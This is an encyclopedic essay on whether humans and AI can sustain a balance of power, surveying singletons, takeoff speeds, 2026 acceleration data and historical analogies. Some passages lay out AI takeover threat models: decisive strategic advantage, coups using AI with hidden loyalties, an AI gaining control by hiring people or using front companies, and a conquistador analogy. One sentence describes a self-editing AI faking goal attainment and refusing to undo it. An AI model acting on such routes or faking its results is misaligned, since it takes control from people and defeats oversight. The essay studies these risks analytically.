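# Humans and artificial minds: can a balance of power last, or will one kind of mind dominate?

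## The question, the kinds of minds and what dominance would mean

Philosophers of artificial intelligence (AI), economists and people who study humanity's long-term future ask whether humans can share power with artificial minds over the long run, or whether one kind of mind will end up with nearly all of it. An artificial mind is any mind that runs on computers. The question is older than the computer. Writers often don't separate the question of whether one kind of mind would dominate from the question of whether that would be bad, though people who agree about the first have disagreed sharply about the second.

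The discussion involves four parties. Unenhanced humans are people as they are now, with whatever tools they own. Enhanced humans are still biological but have gained abilities through genetic selection, drugs, implants or a direct link to computers. An emulation, or upload, is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. AI systems are artificial minds that engineers build or train without copying anybody's brain. These categories can blur. For example, someone who replaces their brain piece by piece with electronics starts as an enhanced human and ends up as something very like an emulation. Members of the same party also won't necessarily act together. Humans have mostly fought other humans, and AI systems might not side with one another either.

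### Dominance, balance and the singleton

Dominance means that one kind of mind, or one agent, holds enough power to decide the future whatever the others want. In a balance of power, no party can impose its will on all the others, because they can resist or inflict more harm than it will accept. The parties can be unequal. For example, a small country with a few nuclear weapons may be safe from a large one that is far stronger.

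In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a related term, the singleton, as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxation. The agency could be a dictator, an AI system, a world democracy or even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. A singleton and dominance by one kind of mind can each exist without the other. Thousands of rival AI companies might exclude humans from every decision with no single power above them, while a world republic in which people and artificial minds both vote would be a singleton that no one kind of mind dominates.

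Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. The main evidence is a long historical trend from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. This trend is suggestive at best, since it has never yet produced a singleton, and Bostrom grants that some technologies, such as cryptography, could work against central control. More importantly, Bostrom claims that a singleton with good enough surveillance and security might be stable for ever.

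A balance of power that faces the same small risk of breaking every year will almost certainly break eventually. Suppose the risk is 1 percent a year and dominance, once established, never reverses. The chance that the balance survives *n* years is then 0.99 to the power *n*, or about 37 percent after a century. With a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, it takes about a thousand years for the chance to fall that low. For a balance to last indefinitely, the yearly risk has to keep falling, fast enough that the chance of survival doesn't shrink toward zero.

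Losing out to another kind of mind can also mean different things. People might not survive, they might survive with a shrinking share of the world's resources, or they might keep their lives and even their wealth but lose the power to make decisions. History has examples of the last two. In an interview with Wilbin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud recalled that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth it created. Kings who had once owned everything became figureheads with little freedom to act. Both groups experienced relative disempowerment, which means losing one's share of influence while still living well. Absolute disempowerment is the loss of the means to meet basic needs. A peasant may suffer it when a landlord encloses the common, even if the country's rulers stay the same.

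### Why machines could gain power without humans losing it

Many arguments about AI assume that if machines gain power, people must lose it. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales examines this assumption by separating "power to", the capacity to do a wide range of things, from "power over", the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. Everyone's "power to" can grow at once. For example, when a researcher cures cancer, the researcher gets rich and the patients regain their health. But when there is domination, Bales's word for illegitimate power over someone, somebody always loses.

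The standard reason for expecting AI systems to gather power is that money, hardware and technology are useful for almost any goal. This is a claim about "power to", the ability to achieve goals. Human defeat would involve power over humans, so inferring it directly from this claim confuses two senses of "power".

The conclusion might still be true, but it needs more premises, and Bales considers two possible motives. An AI system might want control over people to use their labour, or to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. These motives matter only within a middle range of ability, because a weak system could not take control, and a very strong one might have little use for human workers and little to fear from human anger. Even within that range, force would have to work better than trade at getting the system what it wants. Force is risky because humans would fight back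 with the AI systems they still controlled, and where several systems compete, humans could ally with some against others.

The other possibility is that a system gathering land, energy and materials takes what people live on, or changes the world in ways that suit them less, without having any interest in people. This argument relies on a premise about goals instead of on the middle range. The goals must extend over long times and large scales, and more must always count as better. A system that has to make as much money as possible, by any means and forever, might have a use for a continent, while one that has to advise on a single stock trade in the next minute has none.

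Bales also distinguishes two kinds of loss for people. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent life, with food, shelter, friendships and a purpose. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation. Bales describes a case in which the second could happen without the first. Humans hold Earth and have weapons destructive enough, and safe enough from a first strike, that attacking Earth is not worth the risk. AI systems take the rest of the galaxy. Everyone on Earth may flourish, but humanity has almost no say in what happens anywhere else. Humans could prevent their own destruction but do very little else, so whether this counts as a balance of power depends on what one wanted the power for.

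Bales concludes that the matter is unsettled, that the most radical forms of human disempowerment depend on very strong assumptions about AI, and that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative. This is a fair conclusion about the case Bales examines, in which AI systems actively seize power. It does not cover the possibility that a group of humans uses AI to rule everyone else, or that the world becomes too complex for people to steer, both of which Bales sets aside. Bales discusses crowds of AI systems with modest goals only in a footnote, allowing that they could together take a lot by each taking a little, as locusts strip a field.

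### From Butler to Tegmark

The idea that machines might succeed humans was in print by June 1863, when a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*. The letter applied Charles Darwin's new theory to steam engines and watches. Butler conjectured that people were creating their own successors, and that humans would one day be to machines what the horse and the dog are to humans. He expected the machines to be kind masters out of self-interest, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and above all build more of them. That protection would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, which people had every incentive to bring about. The letter ends, perhaps not quite seriously, by calling for the destruction of every machine.

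A century later Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described the world once the guarantee no longer holds. In his book *Mind Children*, he foresaw machines that could manage their own construction and improvement, at which point human DNA would "find itself out of a job". His later book *Robot*, which *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes at length, argues that species almost never survive an encounter with superior competitors. When the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the Americas, northern placental mammals, with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems, wiped out nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec argues that in a completely free market, robots would do the same to people. Robotic industries would bid against one another for matter, energy and space until biological humans could no longer afford to live.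 This is disturbing because it could happen without anyone wishing humans harm.

The argument's weak point is the phrase "completely free", because humans could tax robot companies, whereas marsupials could not tax the newcomers. Moravec saw this, and the same passage accepts that governments might use the proceeds of robot labour to support people in style, perhaps for a long while. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) had already described how this could work. Automation replaces workers but leaves owners in place, humans keep the vote and deny it to robots, and taxes on robot companies pay for a "long, comfortable retirement" for everyone. The same essay also predicts that companies competing for human customers would build ever better models of human psychology and would steer people as adults redirect toddlers. The retired humans would have survival and income, but it is unclear how much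 they would still decide.

Moravec did not mind the prospect of machines succeeding humans. A review of *Robot* in The Futurist (1999) quotes the view that intelligent machines are "children of our minds" and so humanity's proper heirs. Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, thought the same book described a catastrophe.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described four possible outcomes for humans in a world with superintelligence, meaning minds far more intelligent than the best human ones: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He saw isolation, in which humans and superintelligent systems barely interact, as a way of hiding from progress. He thought inferiority might prove unworkable, because the artificial minds would run so much faster, and that it would drain human lives of significance. He preferred integration, in which people become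 superintelligent themselves through enhancement or uploading. To match the speed of artificial minds, they would probably have to give up their biological brains eventually. None of the four outcomes has humans staying biological and dealing with superintelligent minds as equals.

The physicist Max Tegmark drew up a longer list in his book *Life 3.0*, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes its twelve outcomes. AI is in charge in six of them. A Benevolent Dictator rules openly, a Protector God hides its control, a Gatekeeper only blocks the creation of rivals, a Zookeeper keeps some humans around, Conquerors get rid of them, and Descendants replace them gently. In a seventh outcome, the Enslaved God, humans confine a superintelligence and use it. Three more avoid superintelligence altogether, through a surveillance state, a return to pre-technological life or self-destruction.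 In the Egalitarian Utopia, humans, cyborgs and uploads live together without property. In the Libertarian Utopia, humans and superintelligences coexist, and property rights keep the peace. Although Tegmark set out to imagine a wide range of outcomes, only this last one describes a balance of power between humans and artificial minds. The list doesn't measure how likely each outcome is.

### The possible end states

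The table sorts the outcomes by who makes the final decisions, because the same arrangement can be pleasant or terrible for those who live under it.

| End state | Who has the last word | What unenhanced humans depend on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dominance | One AI system, or AI systems as a group | The goals of those systems | Tegmark's Zookeeper |
| Dominance by a few humans who command AI | A company, a government or a small circle | The goodwill of the few | Tegmark's Enslaved God, in selfish hands |
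| Dominance by enhanced humans | People with greatly raised abilities | Fellow feeling, and limits on enhancement | The transformed humans whom Moravec would send off Earth |
| Dominance by emulations | Uploads and their copies | How far uploads still care about biological people | An upload that becomes superintelligent and takes over, as in Bostrom |
| Singleton of mixed membership | A shared government or binding agreement | Their standing within it | A democratic world republic |
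| Lasting balance | Nobody | Their ability to resist, or to make attack too costly | Tegmark's Libertarian Utopia |

Small elites have governed most societies, but rule by a few humans with sufficiently capable machines would be new. Joy reprints a passage explaining why by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose murders Joy condemns but whose reasoning Joy felt obliged to confront. Past elites needed other people's work, which gave those people bargaining power. An elite with such machines would not need that work, so everyone else would lose that power.

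As of December 2026, nobody has emulated a human brain, and human enhancement remains modest, so the current contest is between unenhanced humans and AI systems, and among the humans who control those systems. Bales named game-playing and protein structure prediction as fields where AI far exceeds people, and the list has grown a great deal since. Ownership of AI is concentrated. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that industry produced more than 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2025. She also reports that data centres' demand for electricity rose 17 percent that year, against 3 percent for electricity demand overall. Companies are still subject to courts, taxes and elections, so they are far from dominant. But the question is no longer only academic. Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human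 Sovereignty*, writes that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines.

The end state depends on several mechanisms. Fast growth and cheap copying might give one party a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology or resources large enough to take control of the world. Rivalry and deterrence make this less likely, provided that bargains hold. Bargains may fail because a party that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep today's terms later, which is called a commitment problem. Trade could secure humans a living through comparative advantage. A producer has this advantage in a good when making it means giving up less of other goods than it would for other producers, even if they make it better. Law and property rights might also protect the weaker party if the stronger one has reason to respect them.

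Butler's conjecture concerns natural selection, which would act on lineages. A lineage is a family of AI copies and successors that pass on the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training recipe or policy. States and companies look after people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and they may stop needing them. Enhancement might let people keep pace with AI, and emulations might be allies or rivals. Finally, humans could choose a handover, a deliberate and lasting transfer of final authority to AI systems. Because a handover would be a choice, asking whether it would happen also involves asking whether AI dominance would be good.

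## Speed and copying: whether one system or group could outrun everyone else

An artificial mind is software, so whoever controls it can copy it, run it on faster hardware or rewrite parts of it. Nobody can yet do this to a human brain. Many arguments that one party will outpace all others start from this difference. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) examines its consequences for both AI systems and brain emulations.

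### What software minds can do that people cannot

The simplest advantage is speed. A mind on hardware twice as fast as the brain would have two seconds of thought for each second a person has. Sotala calculates that even a mind 10 percent faster than its rivals gains more than a month of extra thinking time every year, enough to beat those with the same skills and resources.

Much of the recent progress in computing, however, has come from doing more things at once, and not every job can be split up. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the limit on the speedup. If *n* processors can share a fraction *f* of a job and the rest must run in sequence, the job finishes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast. With 10,000 processors and 95 percent of the job shared, the job runs only about 20 times as fast, because the other 5 percent takes as long as before. The extra processors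 may still be useful for a bigger version of the problem.

At present, copying matters more than speed. A person needs two or three decades of upbringing before doing productive work, and Sotala cites a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 for raising an American child to the age of 18. A copy of an artificial mind needs only hardware to run on. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes the GPT models, published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had found it in 88 hours. That makes 880,000 agent-hours, about as many hours as 440 people work in a year, though an agent-hour isn't the same as an hour of a mathematician's work. No university could hire 440 specialists and have a proof within four days. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up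 the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

Running copies still costs money, so the number a party can run depends on how much computing it can pay for, which favours those who are already rich. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) gives OpenAI's own figures for October. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. That works out to a little over $400 for an agent's workday, though the estimate is rough because it divides a median by an average. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

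In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46 percent of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Part of the gain may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Results also varied by type of task, with agents succeeding at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failing at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

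A low success rate matters less when a computer can check the answers. If each attempt has an independent 25 percent chance of success, ten attempts give a 94 percent chance that at least one works, and the computer can identify it. This is one reason mathematics suits large teams of agents. When a person has to check the answers, running more copies mostly adds to that person's reading. OpenAI released three mathematical manuscripts in October and withdrew them the next day because of a sign error, and some of its researchers complained of "AI slop".

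An artificial mind might also change how it thinks. Sotala describes a mind that makes thousands of copies of itself, modifies each one differently, tests them at length and deletes any that are no better. If each improvement makes the mind better at finding the next one, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Better algorithms can improve performance more than better hardware does. On one production-planning benchmark, performance rose by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of about 1,000 coming from hardware and 43,000 from algorithms.

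A mind that can edit itself might make a change that causes it to seem to be reaching its goals when it isn't, and then not want to undo the change. For now, engineers do most of the editing from outside, by training a successor, though AI does a growing part of that work. By Anthropic's count, its Claude models led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. The count relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

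When a surgeon retires, the next one has to learn the skill from the beginning. Artificial minds could in principle pass a skill on directly, provided that designers can separate it from the rest of the mind. Present systems share learning more crudely. When a company trains a better model, every copy of it has the improvement.

Copies might also cooperate better than people. The economist Mancur Olson showed that large groups of self-interested people struggle to reach even goals they share, because each person's contribution makes little difference and each does better by leaving the work to others. Copies without self-interest would not have this problem, and Sotala imagines some that accept deletion as long as other copies carry on. But copies would cooperate this way only if they had the same goals, and two copies with the same weights can be given opposite instructions, such as to work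 for opposing sides in a lawsuit.

Sotala does not claim that all these advantages will arrive. Most of them depend on better hardware or on minds being easy to understand and modify. If general intelligence is a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, improving a mind could be slow. Another objection is that companies, governments and universities are already more capable than any individual, so AI might only make organizations somewhat stronger. Sotala replies that organizations cannot speed up their members' thinking or redesign their brains, and that they become less efficient as they grow. This answers the objection only for organizations made up entirely of people, and the organizations that matter now also own AI.

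### What people still hold

People and their institutions own the chips, data centres and power stations that AI runs on, and can cut off the supply. The law puts people in charge of courts, banks and armies. An AI system cannot own a factory, although Sotala points out that it could accumulate property on its owner's behalf or try to act through a front company.

Somebody also has to build the factories and lay the cables, and machines lag at this physical work. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid robot and set them ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in only 61 of 100 episodes, which is a long way from running a real power station alone.

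All this gives people a good deal of power, but to use it they must notice a problem, agree about it and act in time. An AI system with access to money could also hire people to do its physical work. Sotala warns that artificial minds might stay roughly level with humans for years, or coalitions might keep one another in check, until a breakthrough in hardware or software upsets the balance. A period of balance is therefore weak evidence that the balance will last.

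### How a lead becomes decisive

In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the argument that the first developer of superintelligence would turn its lead into a decisive strategic advantage. Under this "dominance doctrine", AI would take over AI research, and the leader would pull further ahead because progress would no longer have to wait for human researchers. The leader would then use its AI to develop military technology, such as missile defences that can defeat a nuclear strike or cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation. It would use these weapons, or the threat of them, to shut down every rival AI programme and make its lead permanent.

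The argument can fail at any of these points. Rivals may catch up, new weapons need factories and testing, and a nuclear-armed rival may threaten to strike before the leader is ready. The doctrine also assumes that the leader can control what it has built. If it can't, the AI system itself may end up dominant. Amadori and colleagues treat that fear separately, as the extinction doctrine. A third group of experts expects AI to replace much human work without giving anyone a weapon that beats all others.

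The faster capability grows, the larger the advantage from a given head start. If capability doubles every *d* months, a leader that is *L* months ahead of a follower on the same path is 2 to the power *L*/*d* times as capable. A six-month lead therefore makes the leader twice as capable if capability doubles every six months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

| Capability doubles every | Three-month lead | Six-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
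|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 3.5 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

Two of these rows come from measurements. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. METR first estimated that this length doubled every 7 months. *METR Time Horizons* reports that it doubles about every 3.5 months for more recent models. At that rate, a model with a six-month lead can complete tasks 3.3 times as long as its rivals can, up from 1.8 times at the earlier rate.

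Contrary to the dominance doctrine, a lead doesn't have to widen once AI does the research. If the leader and follower grow at the same steady percentage rate, the absolute gap between them grows but the ratio stays the same, and a follower six months behind still reaches each milestone six months later. The ratio grows only if growth itself speeds up or the follower is on a slower path.

Suppose the first doubling of capability takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. After nine months, the leader has doubled its capability twice, while a follower six months behind has not finished its first doubling. The leader is then 2.8 times as capable as the follower. Six weeks later it is 4.8 times as capable, and about three weeks after that, 8.7 times. If this pattern continued, the leader's capability would grow without limit before the end of the twelfth month.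 In reality, a shortage of chips or electricity, or experiments that take a fixed time, would slow the leader down, but it might already be strong enough by then to stop the others.

A single number for capability also leaves out a lot. A model that can complete tasks twice as long isn't twice as good at winning a war. A follower whose copies are half as capable, but who has four times as many chips, might even get more done than the leader on work that can be split among many copies.

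### One winner or many

The best-known argument for a single winner is in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as the effort and skill going into making a system smarter, divided by how hard the system is to improve. Once the system supplies most of that effort itself, each gain adds to the effort and skill available for the next. If going from human level to superintelligence takes days, the first project will probably finish before a second gets close, but if it takes decades, there will probably be several competitors. Bostrom thinks either result is possible if it takes months or years.

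Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to rule the world. Bostrom replies that caution and internal disagreement restrain human governments. An AI system might have neither restraint. Lacking both is plausible for a single system with one goal, but much less so for a company or state that owns such a system.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already defended a more extreme version in a long exchange with the economist Robin Hanson on their shared blog in 2008. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each fission triggers fewer than one further fission on average, but grows by itself once the average is even slightly above one. He also drew on evolution, noting that human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and have much the same design,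 yet only humans have built rockets. He argued that a modest design change might likewise make an unremarkable AI system overwhelmingly powerful, perhaps in one laboratory and within weeks.

Hanson thought this underrated how much progress consists of small improvements made in many places and soon copied. He imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools are good at making better tools, and asked why nobody would expect it to take over the world. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had pursued such a plan in the 1960s. His laboratory invented the mouse and contributed a great deal to personal computing, but never outgrew the rest of the industry. Farming and industry had each sped up the world economy enormously, but others learned the methods and shared in the growth.

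Engelbart's tools still needed people to do the inventing, so their failure to produce a runaway lead is weak evidence about tools that invent. Hanson's point about copying applies to both kinds of tools, because a leader that buys chips, sells services and hires staff from the wider economy constantly gives away information.

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano put numbers on a related view. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth rates a doubling takes more than twenty years, so even this "slow" takeoff would be far faster than anything in history. He reasons that before anyone builds an AI system with an enormous effect, somebody will have built a slightly worse one with a slightly smaller effect, and the rest of the world will already be using it. He answers the chimpanzee comparison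 by arguing that evolution was never selecting for the ability to build a civilization, so that ability could appear suddenly as a by-product. Engineers are always trying to make machines more useful, so they should capture the gains gradually.

If Hanson and Christiano are right, one laboratory is less likely to overtake the rest of the world, but humans could still lose their power to many rival AI companies.

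### What the evidence of 2026 shows

METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic interviewing researchers and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

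Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers speed up. The redactions also bear on Hanson's argument, since they suggest that the know-how would spread if it leaked and that a company can try to keep it secret.

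Other evidence points the same way but is harder to interpret. Anthropic's staff merged 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the calculation, which assumes that today's code is as good and as concise as the old code. Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of 90 percent to April 2024, roughly when companies began building reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

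OpenAI's data show a sharper jump. In November 2026 the company published its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text (here, OpenAI's own code) before the later stages of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that since February 2026 the loss has fallen about seven times faster than before. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw gave a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it finally succeeded, two years of human research took effect at once. If so, the decline will slow again.

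Capability indexes do not show the same break. To explain this difference, researchers at METR hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems by trial and reward. This is a large omission, since pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which OpenAI's models became much more useful (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

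A runaway lead requires AI progress to speed itself up. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks this loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. The first link now looks much stronger than Davidson had thought, and the third a little stronger. The second remains uncertain because researchers need computers to run experiments, and extra labour could end up waiting for them. Speed has already doubled without that bottleneck, which rules out the most pessimistic views, but the bottleneck could still appear later. Davidson concludes that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than expected, and that an explosion in AI progress afterwards is more likely than previously thought but far from certain.

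Forecasters have moved their dates earlier in response. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define a superhuman AI researcher as, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They now think this will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, the forecaster among them who expected it soonest gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. These forecasts rely heavily on the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

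A slowdown could also be deliberate. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on measures such as loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic, welcomes shared measures and publishes Anthropic's loss curve, but warns that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

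Fast growth makes a lead more valuable, but one party must also keep its lead to dominate. METR found an acceleration of 1.4 times when it included all developers' models, and 1.9 times for Anthropic alone. If the difference were real and lasted a year, Anthropic would gain half a year of progress, at the old rate, on the field as a whole. But METR notes that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others are. In either case, Anthropic would not be pulling away as fast as the figures suggest.

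Two facts support Hanson's side. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are only months behind the best private ones. Developers can also narrow the gap through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters reported in November 2026 that one American official considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

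Distillation requires a model that the follower can query, so rivals cannot use it to copy a model that a company keeps to itself. OpenAI's loss data include an internal model well ahead of the one it sells. The lag between public models may therefore understate the real lead, and would understate it most when AI was doing most of the research. At present the evidence fits a close race among a few companies better than one company far ahead, but it comes from a period when those companies were still selling most of what they built.

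### When the winner is a small group of people

A group of people might use AI to seize power while keeping control of the AI. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup has always needed soldiers and officials, who may refuse to help. An AI workforce that obeys one leader would remove that obstacle.

The three authors describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems openly loyal to the head of state alone. The leaders of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems they sell to the army, so that military robots pass every test and later turn on the government. Or a few officials could reserve the most capable models for themselves and use them for planning, persuasion and cyberattacks until they were strong enough to act.

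A group within a powerful state needs a much smaller lead than in Bostrom's scenario, because it has to outrun its own country's courts, parliament and army rather than the whole world. If it includes the president or the general staff, it starts with a large share of the power it wants. A balance of power between countries would not prevent this, since two rival states could each fall to a small group at home.

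There is no historical case to test the argument on, and much depends on how completely armies automate, because soldiers who still have to load the drones can refuse. The proposed remedies are for independent experts to search AI systems for secret loyalties, for companies to share their best models with several institutions, and for governments to buy the AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

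### The conquistadors as a precedent

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters who now expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027, cited three expeditions in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) as evidence that a small force can take over a large society. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized some of the main ports of the Indian Ocean for Portugal with a few ships and a few thousand men. All three commanders were far from home and hugely outnumbered. Their technology was better, but not overwhelmingly so, and they compensated with experience of earlier conquests and skill at turning local powers against each other. Kokotajlo infers that an AI system might need only a moderate advantage over humans to take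 over.

The comparison has entered policy debate. Amadori and colleagues quote a strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks and others that likens a nation that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

A common criticism is that disease explains much of the Spanish success. Smallpox killed a large part of Mexico's population during the war, and an epidemic may have struck the Inca empire before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo responds that Afonso had no such help in Asia. But Afonso took ports and sea routes, not the empires inland, so the conquest that depended least on luck was also the most limited.

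Choosing three successes also makes conquest look easier than it was. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them are known to have reached Mexico alive.

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall disputes the story that a few hundred Spaniards defeated the Aztec empire on their own. Tens of thousands of indigenous allies fought beside Cortés, most of them from Tlaxcala, a state that had long resisted the Aztecs. This weakens the claim that a tiny force can win alone. The precedent is still almost as worrying, because an AI system could also look for human allies, and people with rivals might accept the offer. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to join Cortés, and after the victory they kept some self-government and a number of privileges under the Spanish crown, but they never regained their independence.

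## Deterrence and bargaining: whether rivals keep one another in check

The Tlaxcalans helped Cortés against the Aztecs and so exchanged one dangerous power for a stronger one. For a balance between humans and artificial minds to last, weaker parties would have to avoid that mistake by recognising the most dangerous party in time and combining against it, without starting a war that ruins everyone. Political scientists have studied both problems, though with states in mind.

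### How often states combine against the strongest

Balance-of-power theory predicts that no state will dominate a system of several states, because the others will see the danger and resist. They can form alliances or build up their own strength, often by copying the leader's weapons and methods. Kenneth Waltz, who developed the best-known version of the theory, thought it held in every century.

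Nearly all the evidence for balance-of-power theory came from modern Europe, where one coalition held back Louis XIV and another defeated Napoleon. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) studied eight other cases spanning more than 2,000 years, including Assyria and its neighbours, the rise of Rome, the Warring States of ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800 and East Asia under Chinese leadership. They left out modern Europe because, as Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) explain in the companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History*, evidence from the system that inspired a theory cannot show that the theory applies to any other.

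The researchers first checked whether power stayed divided among several states. Repeatedly, one state instead gained control of the others' foreign policy. They then checked whether states had at least tried to balance, since a real effort might have failed for some unrelated reason. The theory did badly on this test too. The Warring States, for example, failed to hold together against the kingdom of Qin, which had conquered them all by 221 BCE. Eight counterexamples are more than enough to refute a universal claim, but they are weaker evidence of how often balances last, because the cases weren't chosen at random.

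Resisting a rising power is a heavy burden, and every threatened state would prefer its neighbours to bear it. Distant states wait, while weak ones submit early in the hope of mild treatment. Others join the rising power for a share of the spoils. The rising power can encourage all this by buying off one opponent while it fights another. Even a state that wants to resist may pick the wrong enemy, as the Tlaxcalans arguably did, or fail to copy the rising power's reforms because powerful people at home would lose from them.

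Dominance was more likely when the leading state could govern what it conquered, so that each conquest made it stronger, and when no new powers joined from outside. Europe's balance survived partly because Russia and later the United States entered the contest.

Software makes the first condition easier to meet. A conquered people can strike, hide food or rebel, whereas a captured data centre runs whatever its new owner loads onto it. Copies of one AI system might also govern a large territory without the disloyal generals who broke up many empires. The second condition is harder to judge. New AI companies still appear, and Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones. But if a few parties came to own nearly all the world's chips, there would be no outside region where a new power could emerge.

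The theory is still useful in a weaker form. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, a review of four books on the subject, Nexon doubted that more than a weak variant could survive. In a blog post about the review, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), Nexon explained that such a variant would separate the mechanisms from the prediction about the system's overall outcome. States may well arm and seek allies against a threat, but this doesn't guarantee a balance. Similarly, companies and governments will probably try to catch up with a leader in AI, but their efforts are only weak evidence that they'll succeed.

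### Why rivals fight when both lose by it

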